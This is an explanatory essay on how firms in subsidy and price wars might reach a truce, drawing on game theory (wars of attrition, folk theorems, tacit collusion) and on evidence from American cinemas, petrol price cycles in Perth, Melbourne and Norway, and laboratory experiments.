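Investors can also keep a price war going when the firm will never recover its losses. Wansley and Weinstein (2023) argue in *Venture Predation* that venture capital funds have sometimes financed below-cost pricing because they expected to sell their shares before the losses reduced the company's value. Suppose a fund pays 100 million for a fifth of a start-up, and subsidies attract so many customers that the company's valuation rises to 1.5 billion. The fund can then sell its stake for 300 million. If the company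 later fails to raise its prices, whoever bought the shares bears the loss.

This makes it harder to say whether a firm prefers to stop. Its early investors may want a few more months of rapid growth, while its later shareholders would be better off with a truce. A calculation based only on the company's future profits would not show this difference.

### Reputation for fighting

A firm may also fight in one place to discourage rivals elsewhere. Suppose a firm operates in ten cities and faces a different potential entrant in each, one after another. Fighting an entrant costs the firm 30 more than sharing the city, and each later entrant that stays away is worth 20 to it. If fighting in the first city kept just two later entrants out, the firm would gain 40 for the extra 30 it spent.

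The difficulty starts in the tenth and last city, where the firm has no later entrants to deter. It would therefore share the market there, and the last entrant knows this. Since fighting in the ninth city cannot deter the tenth entrant, the firm would share the market in the ninth city too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier city, back to the first, so the firm never fights.

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, and Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, showed that this result changes if entrants see even a small chance that the firm is one that always fights. An ordinary firm then gains by fighting in the early cities, because entrants cannot tell which type it is and stay away. Pretending becomes less valuable as fewer cities remain, and an ordinary firm may stop near the end.

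Such small doubts can have extreme effects in a war of attrition. Gieczewski points out that if there is any chance that A would never surrender, and no such chance for B, then B must surrender immediately. This prediction is difficult to apply to real firms because it is so sensitive to tiny differences in belief. The more useful general point is that a firm that stops subsidising in one city may lose more than its customers there, because its rivals elsewhere may conclude that they can outlast it.

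### The evidence from American cinemas

The main field test concerns cinemas deciding when to close. In 1950, fewer than one in ten American households had a television, and by 1960 almost nine in ten did. Cinemas usually had a single screen and mostly fixed costs, so when their audiences shrank they could only stay open or close. A cinema could easily count its rivals' customers, but it could not easily find out their rent or their profits from snacks.

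*Estimating a War of Attrition* (Takahashi, 2015) uses records of cinemas in 2,606 counties between 1949 and 1955 to estimate a version of Fudenberg and Tirole's model with more than two firms. It estimates that cinemas closed 2.7 years later on average than they would have if they had maximised the industry's total profits.

Takahashi's 2013 draft attributes only 3.7 per cent of this delay, or about five weeks, to a war of attrition in the strict sense, in which cinemas were losing money and hoping that a rival would close. In counties with two cinemas, the figure was about eight weeks. The rest of the delay came from cinemas that still covered their costs. Closing earlier would have raised their rivals' profits by more than it reduced their own, but they had no reason to take that into account. Competition and uncertainty together reduced cinemas' profits by 4.9 per cent in the median county.

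Falling demand probably kept the true wars short, because waiting cost more each year and the profit from outlasting a rival shrank. When Takahashi simulated the same market with constant demand, uncertainty about rivals delayed closures in two-cinema counties by 1.84 years on average. That figure is more relevant to a subsidy war in a market that is not declining, but it is simulated rather than observed.

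The estimates also depend on the assumption that cinemas played this game. Takahashi could not observe what cinemas believed about their rivals, and inferred the effect of uncertainty from when they closed. In counties with two or three cinemas, the model predicted the exact number of closures 59 per cent of the time. Closures were permanent, so the study measures how long firms wait for a rival to leave. It cannot show how long two firms would wait for each other to begin a truce if both intended to stay.

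## Could the firms end the war without an agreement?

Firms that would lose by stopping alone may still be able to keep a truce, although Chen claims otherwise. Once both have stopped, whether either gains by subsidising again depends on how the other responds.

### The folk theorem

The folk theorem, so called because it was common knowledge among game theorists before anyone published it, describes what firms can sustain when they compete repeatedly. If the game repeats forever and the firms are patient enough, they can earn in an equilibrium any average profits that some pattern of play would produce, provided each firm gets more than the lowest level its rivals could hold it to.

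In the monthly table from the first section, B can limit A to 1 million a month by always subsidising. The theorem therefore covers every feasible pattern that gives both firms more than 1 million a month on average. One is a truce, which gives each firm 2 million. In another, B never subsidises and A subsidises in three months out of ten, so A averages 2.3 million and B 1.4 million.

Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved the result for subgame-perfect equilibria, in which every threat is believable. With two players, the result holds if both are patient enough. After a breach, each player holds the other's profit down for a fixed number of periods, and then both return to the original pattern. With three or more players, the proof also requires that the players' profits can vary independently, so that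 those who carry out a punishment can be rewarded for it.

An earlier version by Friedman uses the simpler threat from the first section, which is to return permanently to an equilibrium of the one-period game. That threat can sustain any outcome that all the players prefer to that equilibrium.

The theorem shows that peace is possible but doesn't predict it. *Folk Theorems for the Observable Implications of Repeated Games* (Rasmusen, 1992) shows that equilibrium rules out almost no observable behaviour over any limited stretch of an endless game. The theory would fit two years of war followed by a truce, or two years of truce followed by a war.

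### Keeping a truce in the worked example

Suppose A and B have 50 customers each and neither pays a subsidy, so each customer is worth 100. A now breaks the truce by paying 6 for one month. This costs it 6 per customer, and from the next month it has a fifth of B's customers as well. If B never reacts, A gains

0.9 × 0.2 × 100 = 18

for an outlay of 6. The truce therefore cannot last if both firms simply hold back whatever happens.

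If B responds with permanent war, A's customers are worth only 40 each from the next month on. Per original customer, A gets

4 + 0.9 × 1.2 × 40 = 47.2,

compared with 100 for keeping the truce. B's threat is believable because permanent war is an equilibrium in this example however the firms divide the market. A trigger strategy can therefore keep the truce.

The firms might prefer a shorter punishment. If B fights for one month and then returns to the truce, A gets

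4 + 0.9 × 1.2 × (4 + 0.9 × 100) = 105.5,

so breaking the truce still pays. Two months of war reduce this to 99.7, which is just enough to deter A. The punishment has to outweigh a lasting gain, because A returns to the truce with 60 customers instead of 50.

A small firm is harder to deter than a large one because it pays the subsidy to few existing customers and can win many from its rival. The table gives the shortest war that would deter a firm if the truce then resumed and held.

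| Firm's share of the market | Months of war needed to deter it |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0 |
| 60% | 1 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 40% | 4 |
| 30% | 6 |
| 20% | 11 |
| 10% | no war is long enough |

Once A has broken the truce and the two-month war is over, B has only 40 customers, so the threat of another two-month war would no longer deter B. The firms would need a plan in which the length of the punishment depends on their market shares.

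A quicker punishment is for A to give the customers back. After the breach, A holds back for a month while B subsidises, and a fifth of A's 60 customers move to B. The truce then resumes at 48 to 52. Breaking the truce is now worth only

4 + 0.9 × 1.2 × (10 + 0.9 × 0.8 × 100) = 92.6,

so this single month deters A, although a month of mutual war did not. A would also accept the punishment. Going along with it is worth 82 per customer, while refusing for a month and then giving way is worth 77.8.

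The firms could even base such a rule on market share alone, with the larger firm holding back until the shares are nearly even again. Markov strategies, which ignore how the shares came about, can therefore sometimes deter a breach. In Cabral's model of managers who want to be first, the fear of a price war similarly restrains the smaller firm without collusion. But a rule based on shares would also penalise a firm that grew because its app was better.

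### When a breach changes the market for good

Even the threat of permanent war cannot deter a firm with less than about 11 per cent of the market from breaking a truce. A firm with 10 customers out of 100, for example, would win 18 more by breaking it. Having 28 customers worth 40 each in the war is better for the firm, even after discounting, than having 10 customers worth 100 each in the truce.

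Greater patience doesn't make the truce easier to keep. As δ approaches 1, the share below which a firm breaks the truce rises slightly, from 10.7 to 11.8 per cent, because a month of breaking it brings customers who stay for good, and a more patient firm values them more. In an ordinary repeated game, the firm would gain only a month of extra profit, which hardly matters to a very patient firm.

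In *A Folk Theorem for Stochastic Games*, Dutta (1995) extends the folk theorem to games in which a state, such as market share, changes over time depending on what the players do. Fudenberg and Yamamoto (2009), in *The Folk Theorem for Irreducible Stochastic Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring*, explain the extra condition this requires, which is that whatever one player does, the others can act so that the state can still move from any value to any other. The starting state then has almost no effect on the long-run profits of very patient players. Fudenberg and Yamamoto also extend the result to players who see only a noisy public signal of what the others did.

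The worked example does not meet this condition. A firm that always subsidises never loses a customer, so its rival cannot reduce its share. The general theorem therefore does not determine whether a truce is possible, and the answer has to be calculated directly, as above. The condition could hold if customers switched between the apps at random, so that any lead eventually faded.

Dutta's result also describes players so patient that the time between changes of state hardly matters. Pęski and Wiseman (2015), in *A folk theorem for stochastic games with infrequent state changes*, study firms that can act very often while the state changes slowly. Their model fits a voucher war better, since a firm can change its vouchers overnight but needs months to gain much market share. In this model, the profits firms can sustain usually depend on the state they start in.

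A truce with a very small firm may still be possible if the large firm first lets it grow. With 90 customers against 10, the large firm could stop subsidising for a month while the small one continues, which would move the shares to 72 and 28. The large firm would get 82 per original customer, compared with 40 in a permanent war, and the small firm would have enough to lose for a threat to work.

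### Vouchers that the rival cannot see

All these threats depend on B knowing when A has broken the truce. If A sends its vouchers privately to B's customers, B may notice only that its sales are down, which bad weather could also cause. Clarke (1983) credits the economist George Stigler with the point that what looks like cheating may be just an unusual month in the data.

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, model firms that see the market price but not each other's output or the level of demand. The price falls if a rival secretly produces more, but also if demand is weak. The firms keep output low as long as the price stays above a certain threshold. If it falls below the threshold, they compete for a set time and then return to low output.

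In this equilibrium no firm cheats, so every price war starts because of bad luck. The firms still have to fight, because if they excused every low price as bad luck, a firm could cheat without being punished.

In the worked example, suppose A and B can see only the average price that customers pay. A breach always pushes it below the agreed level, and in one truce month in ten it falls that low by chance. These false alarms make the truce less valuable, so two months of war no longer deter a breach, but three months do. The firms then spend about three months in every 13 at war, and a customer is worth 88.2 at the start of a truce month instead of 100. If the firms responded to the first alarm with permanent war, a customer would be worth only 71.6.

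Noise therefore makes a truce more expensive without ruling it out. Firms may also do better if they don't treat every suspicious month alike. In Escobar and Llanes (2015), *Cooperation Dynamics in Repeated Games of Adverse Selection*, a price cut may signal that a firm's private circumstances have changed. Its rivals forgive the cut and adjust to it, but they count the cuts and punish the firm if there are suspiciously many.

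Delivery apps also differ from the firms in Green and Porter's model, which hide their output and face a visible price. An app can hide its vouchers more easily than its order numbers. Harrington and Skrzypacz (2007) study markets with private prices and public sales, which they note was Stigler's original case. An app that watches its rival's order numbers has some protection against secret vouchers, though it cannot be sure why they rise.

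### Busy months

A truce can also be hard to sustain when both firms see exactly what is happening. *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms* (Rotemberg and Saloner, 1984 working paper; final version 1986) considers firms that observe demand before they set prices. A firm that undercuts its rivals in a boom gains a lot of business at once, but the punishment comes later, when demand will probably be back to normal, so it is no larger than usual.

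Suppose two firms would earn 10 each in a normal period at the most profitable price and 40 each in a boom, and that booms occur half the time. By undercutting slightly, a firm can take its rival's profit as well as its own, but both firms then earn nothing in every later period. With a δ of 0.6, future profits are worth 1.5 times the average profit per period. If the firms tried to earn 40 each in booms, that average would be 25, so a firm that cheated in a boom would gain 40 and lose future profits worth only 37.5.

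The firms can keep the truce by lowering their prices in booms until each earns only 30. The average profit is then 20 and the punishment is 30, so neither firm gains by cheating. If the boom brings more buyers without changing what each would pay, the price is lower in the boom than in a normal period. Firms in a subsidy war could do the same by allowing each other a small subsidy in busy months. But Rotemberg and Saloner note that if firms can choose only between the full collusive price and open competition, they will compete in booms.

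Price wars follow weak demand in Green and Porter's model, where firms cannot see the level of demand, while prices are low when demand is strong in Rotemberg and Saloner's, where they can. Rotemberg and Saloner argue that the evidence better supports price wars in booms, citing American railways in the 1880s, car makers in the 1950s, and cement, whose price tended to fall in expansions and rise in recessions.

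Their argument needs adjusting for the worked example, in which breaking a truce costs money now and pays off later. If existing customers order twice as much in December, a breach costs twice as much, because the firm pays the subsidy on twice as many orders. A breach is more tempting in months when many people are choosing an app. If breaking the truce in such a month increased A's customers by half instead of a fifth, the war needed to deter A would last seven months instead of two.

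### A third firm

Every additional firm makes a truce harder to keep. In Rotemberg and Saloner's model, a firm that undercuts N − 1 equal rivals takes all their profits. With steady demand, the threat of permanent competition deters it only if

N ≤ 1/(1 − δ).

With a δ of 0.6, two firms can keep the highest price but three cannot. With a δ of 0.9, up to ten can.

The limit in the worked example is similar. With three equal firms, one that breached could win a fifth of each rival's customers, increasing its own by 40 per cent. It takes five months of war to deter a breach. With ten equal firms, each has only a tenth of the market, and even a permanent war would not deter any of them.

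A third firm also makes it harder to identify who broke a truce, and a general war punishes the innocent firm along with the guilty one. Fudenberg and Maskin's result partly addresses this problem. If the firms can see who cheated and can vary each firm's profit separately, they can aim the punishment at the cheat and reward the firms that carry it out. They might do this through market shares, by letting a loyal firm gain customers at the cheat's expense. But such a plan is complicated, and three firms would have to arrive at it without discussing it.

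The third firm may also arrive after the truce has begun. While A and B each pay 6, an entrant that pays 6 wins nobody from them. If both have stopped, the same offer wins a fifth of their 100 customers within a month. Even if permanent war follows, those 20 customers are worth

0.9 × 20 × 40 = 720

to the entrant. A threat to fight would therefore not keep out a firm that could enter for less than 720. Chen's account of China's delivery market has a similar pattern. Two apps held about 95 per cent of it until JD.com's entry in 2025 set off a subsidy war.

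A and B could respond by cutting their subsidies only to 3. If the number of customers the entrant wins is proportional to the difference between offers, it would win half as many and gain 360, while A and B would earn 7 per customer instead of 4. The best truce they can keep may therefore include some subsidy. If entry is expensive enough, for example because a new app has to recruit couriers and restaurants, they can stop subsidising completely.

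### Agreeing on a date and a division

Firms may find a truce hard to begin even if it would be easy to keep. *Theory of Collusion* (Harrington, 2015), a set of lecture slides, separates the condition for keeping a high price from the cost to a firm of raising its price first. In the worked example, the threat of permanent war is far more than enough to sustain an even truce, but each firm would still prefer that the other stopped subsidising first.

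They could avoid that problem by stopping on the same day, if both knew which day to choose. Suppose A plans to stop in June and to resume subsidising if B has not stopped too, while B has the same plan for July. A stops in June, sees B still subsidising and resumes, so the war continues even though each firm had a sensible plan to end it.

The firms may also disagree about market shares. In the worked example, a firm would rather have an immediate truce with 21 customers than fight for ever with 50. Both firms would therefore prefer a wide range of divisions to endless war, but each would like to gain customers before the truce begins. The existing division is an obvious compromise, because no customers move if both firms stop together. The division can also change over time. In *Collusive Price Leadership Among Firms with Different Discount Factors*, Liu (2024) derives an arrangement in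 which less patient firms start with the largest share and gradually give it up to more patient ones.

### How much do the firms need to understand?

In *A theory of collusion with partial mutual understanding*, Harrington (2017) asks whether firms can raise prices without a shared understanding of the whole plan. In the model, all firms believe that each will at least match a rival's price rise, up to some limit, and that prices will return permanently to the competitive level if any firm does not. They do not share a view of who will lead, when, or how far prices will rise.

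This limits how far prices can rise. Suppose two firms have no costs, and each one's sales equal 12 minus twice its own price plus its rival's price. They charge 4 when they compete, and their combined profit would be highest at 6. With a δ of 0.5, the threat of a permanent return to 4 could keep them at 5.88 if they were already charging it. But neither firm would be the first to raise its price above 4.80, because it would lose more while its rival caught up than it would gain afterwards.

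A firm might raise its price further if it expected its rival to respond with another rise. Harrington rules this out by working down from the highest price that rivals will match. No firm would lead a rise to that price, because its rivals would not then raise theirs above it. The firms know this, so none would lead a rise to the price just below it either, and the argument continues down to about 4.80. The limit is higher for patient firms. With a δ of 0.9, a firm would lead the price up to 5.71.

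Prices may not rise at all if each firm expects the other to raise its price first. Harrington argues that firms can overcome this by learning. If they start by giving some probability to every course of prices that fits their shared beliefs, and revise these probabilities correctly as they watch each other, they eventually predict future prices well. A firm that sees nobody else will go first then has a reason to do so itself, and prices almost certainly end up close to the limit.

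That conclusion depends on each firm being sure that the other will match a price rise. *Signaling and tacit collusion in an infinitely repeated Prisoners’ Dilemma* (Harrington and Zhao, 2012) models players who lack this certainty. Each player is either patient enough to cooperate or interested only in the present, and does not know which type the other is. A patient player can reveal its type by cooperating, but would rather the other did so first. In the equilibria the paper studies, a patient player therefore cooperates with some probability each period.

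Every period without cooperation makes both players more pessimistic. Suppose each thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the other is patient, and a patient player cooperates with a probability of 20 per cent. After one period in which neither does, the estimate falls to

0.5 × 0.8/(1 − 0.5 × 0.2) = 44 per cent.

The chance that cooperation begins in the next period keeps falling but never reaches zero. Two patient players may never cooperate, although neither gives up completely.

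Doubt about whether the rival would also stop is not enough on its own to justify fighting forever. In the worked example, even a small chance that the rival would respond with a truce made stopping worthwhile, unless the rival would see it as weakness. The firms delay mainly because waiting might be even better than stopping now.

### Announcing a rise before making it

A public announcement can reduce both the doubt and the loss involved in stopping first. Suppose A announces that it will end its subsidy on 1 June, and B announces the same date. If both then stop, each gets 100 per customer, and neither has lost customers by going first. If B does not announce a date, A can withdraw its announcement. Neither firm has promised anything, but each has a reason to stop on the day if it expects the other to resume the war should it keep subsidising.

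US airlines used such announcements, according to Harrington. An airline would publish a higher fare that passengers could not buy until a later date, and wait. If its rivals published the same fare, they all raised their prices on the same day. Otherwise, the airline withdrew the fare.

An announcement can also make firms more confident that others will match a price increase, even if it gives no date or price. On a call with financial analysts, the head of the truck-rental company U-Haul called undercutting by its rival Budget senseless and proposed a move to price leadership. The Federal Trade Commission treated this as an invitation to collude.

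Harrington gives several reasons why firms often lead by raising their actual prices rather than by announcing increases, even though they lose sales by doing so. They may have no public channel that all their rivals follow, they may not want to attract the attention of the competition authorities, or the authorities may have banned such announcements. Supermarkets in Britain and petrol stations in the United States, for example, have led with actual price rises.

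## Who raises the price first when petrol stations have undercut each other to the floor?

In many cities, petrol stations undercut each other a little each day until they have hardly any margin left, and then one of them has to raise its price while the others are still cheap. This happens every week or two. Researchers can often see every station's daily price, so they can check who went first and what happened next.

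### One price cycle, step by step

Economists usually explain these cycles with the model in *A Theory of Dynamic Oligopoly, II*. Two firms sell the same product and take turns setting a price, which each keeps until its next turn. All buyers go to the cheaper firm, or split evenly if the prices are equal. The firms use Markov strategies, in which each chooses its price based only on its rival's current price.

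In the paper's example, restated in whole numbers, the product costs nothing to supply and the price can be anything from 0 to 6. A firm that serves the whole market earns 5 at a price of 1, 8 at 2, 9 at 3, 8 at 4 and 5 at 5. It earns nothing at 0 or 6. The table shows one round, which begins when both firms are at 0 and A raises its price.

| Period | Move | A earns | B earns |
|---|---|---|---|
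| 1 | A raises its price to 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | B sets 4 | 0 | 8 |
| 3 | A cuts to 3 | 9 | 0 |
| 4 | B cuts to 2 | 0 | 8 |
| 5 | A cuts to 1 | 5 | 0 |
| 6 | B cuts to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 14 | 16 |

A loses no profit by raising its price from 0, because it was earning nothing. But it has no sales until its next turn, while B can charge 4 and still be cheaper. B therefore earns more over the round and earns it sooner. If the firms are very patient, a firm whose rival has just raised its price to 5 is about 6.7 better off than one whose rival still charges 0.

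Both firms want the price to rise, but each wants the other to raise it. When the price is 0, they are in a war of attrition like those described earlier, and each decides at random whether to raise its price. With δ close to 1, a firm does so with a probability of about 0.7 on its turn. If firm A leads one rise, it also has the first turn when the price returns to 0, so it leads the next rise about 77 per cent of the time. The same firm leading several times in a row therefore does not rule out random waiting.

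The firms would earn more if they both stayed at 3, the monopoly price. Each keeps undercutting because it expects the other to undercut regardless, and Maskin and Tirole call this mistrust "self-justifying". On average, the two firms together earn about 4.7 a period, just over half of what a monopolist would.

The same market also has an equilibrium in which the price stays at 3. A firm that cuts to 2 earns 8 at once, but the rival then drops to 1. If the first firm then returns to 3, it earns nothing for two periods, so it makes 8 over three periods instead of the 13.5 it would have made by staying at 3. In this market, a firm needs to know only its rival's current price to punish a cut, so even Markov strategies can support a truce.

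In *gasoline markets*, a survey of the research, Houde (2010) points out that two of the model's assumptions fit petrol badly. Real drivers do not react instantly to price differences, and stations can change their prices often and at the same time as each other.

### Perth and the 24-hour rule

Since January 2001, the law has required petrol retailers in Perth, Australia, to send the government their next day's prices by 2 pm. The government publishes them at 2.30 pm, and they apply for 24 hours from 6 am the next day (Byrne and de Roos, 2019, *Learning to Coordinate*). If BP raises its price for Wednesday, its rivals find out on Tuesday afternoon, half an hour after the deadline for their own Wednesday prices, so BP is alone at the higher price for at least a day.

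A station can lose a lot of money by raising its price even a day before its rivals. Wang's estimates in *Station level gasoline demand in an Australian market with regular price cycles* include price elasticities of −6.2 and −18.8, so a station that raises its price by 1 per cent loses about 6 or 19 per cent of its sales. If those elasticities stayed the same for larger price differences, a station that charged 10 per cent more than its rivals would lose between 45 and 83 per cent of its sales.

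Wang (2009), in *(Mixed) Strategy in Oligopoly Pricing*, compares Perth's prices before and under the law. Prices moved in cycles in both periods, as the Maskin and Tirole model predicts. However, one firm regularly led the price rises before the law, while different firms led them under it, according to Tveito (2022), *Price Coordination and Consumer Behavior*. Wang attributes this change to the law making it more costly to lead. Wang also finds that random choice predicts who led under the law better than the alternative hypotheses do.

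This is good evidence that firms saw leading as a burden and tried to leave it to each other. It is weaker evidence that managers were randomising, because the choice of leader can also look random if it depends on things a researcher doesn't see, such as a firm's fuel stocks. The shape of the cycle also doesn't show whether the firms were talking to each other. Wang (2008), in *Collusive Communication and Pricing Coordination in a Retail Gasoline Market*, studied an Australian cartel that arranged its price rises by communicating directly, and the same model fitted its prices well.

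The price leader in Perth did not keep changing, although the law remained in force. Between 2004 and 2009, three shocks interrupted the price cycle: the arrival of the supermarket chain Coles, the American hurricanes of 2005 and the oil price swings of 2008 and 2009. BP restarted the cycle each time.

### How BP established a regular day

BP was Perth's largest petrol retailer, with about 22 per cent of the stations. Byrne and de Roos suggest that its size made its price rises easy to notice, and that it may have known more about its rivals' costs because it owned the only refinery nearby.

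In April 2009, BP began raising its prices every Wednesday at nearly all its stations. Its rivals followed every Thursday. In August, Caltex switched to Fridays and the other firms followed, but BP kept to Wednesdays. For the next four months, BP's prices were 10 to 15 per cent above its rivals' two days a week. In December, BP gave up and moved to Fridays as well. Without a leader, the cycle became unstable and remained so until February 2010.

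BP then went back to leading on Wednesdays, but its rivals struggled to agree on a day to follow. In one week in March, BP skipped its Wednesday rise and raised prices at 38 stations on Thursday. The following week, Caltex, Woolworths and Coles all raised prices on Thursday. BP returned to Wednesdays, this time with only some of its stations.

About ten weeks later, BP again skipped its Wednesday rise and raised its prices on Thursday instead. Caltex did the same, but Coles and Woolworths waited until Friday, so they still needed to see another firm go first. BP led again the next week. The next two times BP waited until Thursday, Coles and Woolworths raised their prices that day without a lead. In August 2012, BP stopped leading, and from then on the firms raised their prices on the same day without first seeing what the others would do.

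BP also made it cheaper to lead price rises over time. It used 17 stations to lead in one week in mid-2010, 12 to 16 in January 2011 and usually ten or fewer in 2012. From 2011 it changed the leading stations every four weeks, so no station got a lasting reputation for being expensive. BP's other stations lost nothing from the early rise, but rivals could still see the intended price on the government's website. Until August 2012, in at least nine weeks out of ten, the major firms' usual Thursday price was exactly the price BP had shown on Wednesday.

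The retailers reached a common pattern for price cuts in a similar way. BP tried daily cuts of exactly 2 cents a litre between April and June 2009 and returned to them in March 2010. By April, more than half of the stations of each of the four largest retailers were making the same cuts. Six such cuts take 12 cents off the price between one Thursday and the next. Before 2010, stations undercut each other until the price was close to cost. Afterwards, the price rose each Thursday regardless of how much margin was left, so it no longer had to reach the floor first.

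Perth's average retail margin rose from 4.85 cents a litre before March 2010 to 10.01 cents afterwards. Part of this increase also occurred in other Australian cities. Relative to those cities, Perth's margin grew by 1.00 to 3.49 cents, or 19 to 64 per cent, depending on the period used. The 3.49-cent estimate is measured from a period that includes the conflict between BP and Caltex, and leaving out the weeks when the cycle broke down lowers it to 2.40 cents.

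Margins kept growing after BP stopped leading. Thursday margins rose from about 16 cents in August 2012 to 19 cents in January 2015. A station that charged 2 cents more than the typical price on Thursday usually cut its price by 4 cents on Friday instead of 2, which brought it back to the typical price. So Perth's stations needed a leader to establish the pattern, but they could maintain it without one.

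Byrne and de Roos cannot rule out that the firms also spoke to each other. But the rivals adapted slowly and at different speeds, as one would expect if they were learning from prices. BP's missed Wednesdays are also easier to explain if it did not know what its rivals would do.

### When leading costs very little

Elsewhere, the same firms often raise prices first. Lewis (2012), in *Price leadership and coordination in retail gasoline markets with price cycles*, found that in cities in the American Midwest, one chain starts each price rise by moving all its stations to a single price. Most competitors match that price exactly within 24 hours. According to *Price Cycles and Price Leadership in Gasoline Markets*, major brands such as Esso and Shell lead the rises in Ontario, and independent stations undercut them. Houde reports that Slade found the same division of roles in Vancouver, where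 independents were also more likely to start price wars.

In the Maskin and Tirole model, the follower undercuts the leader. In the Midwest, most followers match the leader's price, so the leader loses sales only until they do. Tveito measured this loss in Norway, where four chains control over 90 per cent of the market and no law limits how often they can change prices. The largest chain led a price rise every Monday. In some weeks, a chain also led a rise on Thursday, so Tveito could compare weeks with and without the Thursday rise.

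The chain that raised its price first on Thursday lost only 0.5 per cent of its market share over the week. Its average margin was 25 per cent higher than in a week without the extra rise, and its profit was 21 per cent higher. Its sales on Thursday fell by 4 per cent more than its rivals' did, but it earned the higher margin for longer, and over the week it did no worse than the firms that followed.

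The comparison is fair only if the two kinds of week were otherwise alike. Sales and margins moved similarly in both on the days before the Thursday rise, which supports that assumption. The leader's loss was small mainly because its rivals usually followed within a few hours, in the middle of the working day, when traffic was light. Tveito calculates that even if the leader had sold nothing until all the nearby stations followed, it would have lost only about 3 per cent of its weekly sales.

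Once prices reach the floor, whether a chain will raise them first therefore depends less on how readily drivers switch stations than on how long rivals take to follow. In Norway rivals followed within hours, and the large chains were willing to go first regularly. In Perth they took at least a day, and BP gradually reduced the number of stations where it raised prices first.

### Bargaining over the delay

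Even when everyone knows who will lead, the followers can disagree about how long to wait. *Negotiating Coordination* (Byrne, 2026) studies this in Melbourne, where six large retailers could see each other's prices almost immediately through a private data service.

BP and Coles raised prices first and let Woolworths follow some hours later, according to UNSW BusinessThink's *How petrol retailers coordinate prices to increase profits*. The delay was meant to give Woolworths extra sales in return for going along with the rise. Woolworths kept trying to lengthen it. When the delay became too long, BP and Coles let prices collapse, once selling below wholesale cost for four weeks. Over about 18 months of instability, the usual day for price rises drifted from Wednesday to the following Monday.

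Byrne interprets these price wars as messages as well as punishments. By selling at a loss, a leader showed that it would not accept the longer delay Woolworths was asking for. The retailers finally settled on a pattern in which a few stations raise prices first and the rest of the market follows over several days. Margins at the bottom of the cycle stay close to zero, so a firm gains little by staying there longer. The change took about five years and raised margins by 30 per cent, according to *Negotiating Coordination*.

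Byrne argues that Perth reached its new pattern faster because its retailers could not bargain over the hour at which to raise prices. A law that makes it more expensive to raise prices first can therefore also help firms settle on a pattern, by leaving them less to disagree about.

Firms can also benefit from seeing less of their rivals' behaviour. In December 2015, Coles lost access to the data service, and with it a detailed view of its rivals' prices, as part of a court settlement. Byrne, de Roos and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, find that competition then weakened. They argue that Coles became committed to its own prices because it could no longer react to every change. Rivals have more reason to follow a price rise if they know that the firm will not quickly withdraw it.

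### What carries over to a subsidy war

A driver who avoids BP on Wednesday can easily come back on Thursday. Tveito looked at four occasions when a Norwegian chain became the regular price leader and found no sign that its loss of sales grew over time. In the earlier worked example, a fifth of a firm's customers leave in the month it stops subsidising and do not return. If delivery customers behave like this, going first costs a delivery firm much more than it costs a petrol station, even though drivers react more strongly on the day the price rises.

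A quick reply would still shorten the price war. In the worked example, two firms that each hoped the other would stop first fought for an average of 2.9 months, assuming that a firm took a month to agree to a truce after its rival stopped. If it agreed within a day, and the first to stop lost only a day's share of those customers, the average wait would fall to between two and three days. Delivery apps could reply that quickly if they noticed the stop and were sure what it meant.

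Petrol stations have an advantage here because they display their prices. In Perth, a rival could see BP's prices on a public website the afternoon before they took effect. Private vouchers are much harder to see, so an app company that wanted to copy BP would have to make the end of its discounts obvious to its rival, for example by publicly ending them all in one city. This would put only some of its customers at risk, just as BP limited its risk by raising prices at a few stations first, but the rival could still mistake the move for a retreat.

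BP also had more than three years of almost weekly price rises in which to learn how its rivals would respond, and when an attempt failed, it usually lost a few days' sales. Two firms in a subsidy war may get only a few chances to begin a truce, and could permanently lose customers each time one fails. The Perth evidence shows that rivals can find a common pattern through prices alone, but gives little reason to think they could do so at the first attempt.

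## What do people do when they play these games in the laboratory?

Researchers could see every petrol station's price in Perth, but not what the managers believed about their rivals. In a laboratory, the experimenter decides what profits players can make and what they know, and can change one rule while keeping the rest the same. The subjects are usually students, who earn money according to how well they play. To imitate a contest with no fixed end, the experimenter lets chance decide after each period whether the game continues. A 75 per cent chance of continuing gives players the same reason to care about later periods as a δ of 0.75.

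### Do people hold out too long?

In simple wars of attrition, experimenters have found little sign that players keep spending because of what they have already spent, a common explanation of long price wars. Hörisch and Kirchkamp (2008), in *Less fighting than expected*, compared wars of attrition with first-price all-pay auctions, in which each player pays its full bid. If A is prepared to spend 50 and B 80, they pay those amounts in the auction, but a war of attrition ends when each has spent 50. Players spent more than theory predicts in the auction, but less than it predicts in the war of attrition. In an earlier paper with the same title, Kirchkamp reports that the shortfall was greatest when the bidding unfolded over time, as it does in a price war.

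Oprea, Wilson and Zillante (2013), in *War of Attrition*, ran 3,800 contests based on Fudenberg and Tirole's model, in which firms don't know each other's costs. The less efficient firm tended to leave, and at about the time the model predicts. Players behaved much the same whether the experimenter described their results as gains or losses, although one might expect them to hold on longer when facing losses. But describing earnings as losses is a mild test compared with a company losing billions.

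These players were deciding when to leave a contest for good. A game studied by the economists Lacomba, Lagos and colleagues is closer to a truce, because both sides remain afterwards. Each player divides its effort between producing something and fighting over what both have produced. When the same players met repeatedly, some groups stopped fighting altogether, often after much conflict. To reach peace, they first had to send a costly signal, as a firm does when it stops its subsidy alone.

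### When do players try to drive a rival out?

The evidence on predatory pricing, in which a firm sets low prices to force a rival out, depends on the design of the experiment. Bruttel and Glöckner (2017) recount that Isaac and Smith made the first attempt to produce it in a laboratory in 1985 and found none, even in conditions that strongly favoured it. Harrison found some in 1988, in an experiment with several markets. Extra markets could matter because they make a reputation for fighting more valuable, and because a rival forced out of one market can move to another.

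A cost advantage makes fighting more attractive still. In *Hunting Unicorns?* (Edlin, Roux and colleagues, 2019), an incumbent can make each unit for 20 and a potential entrant for 30. Being in the market costs a firm 250 a period, while a firm that stays out receives 50. Buyers take 80 − *p* units from the firm with the lower price, *p*. The incumbent's most profitable monopoly price is 50, which earns it 30 × 30 − 250 = 650 a period.

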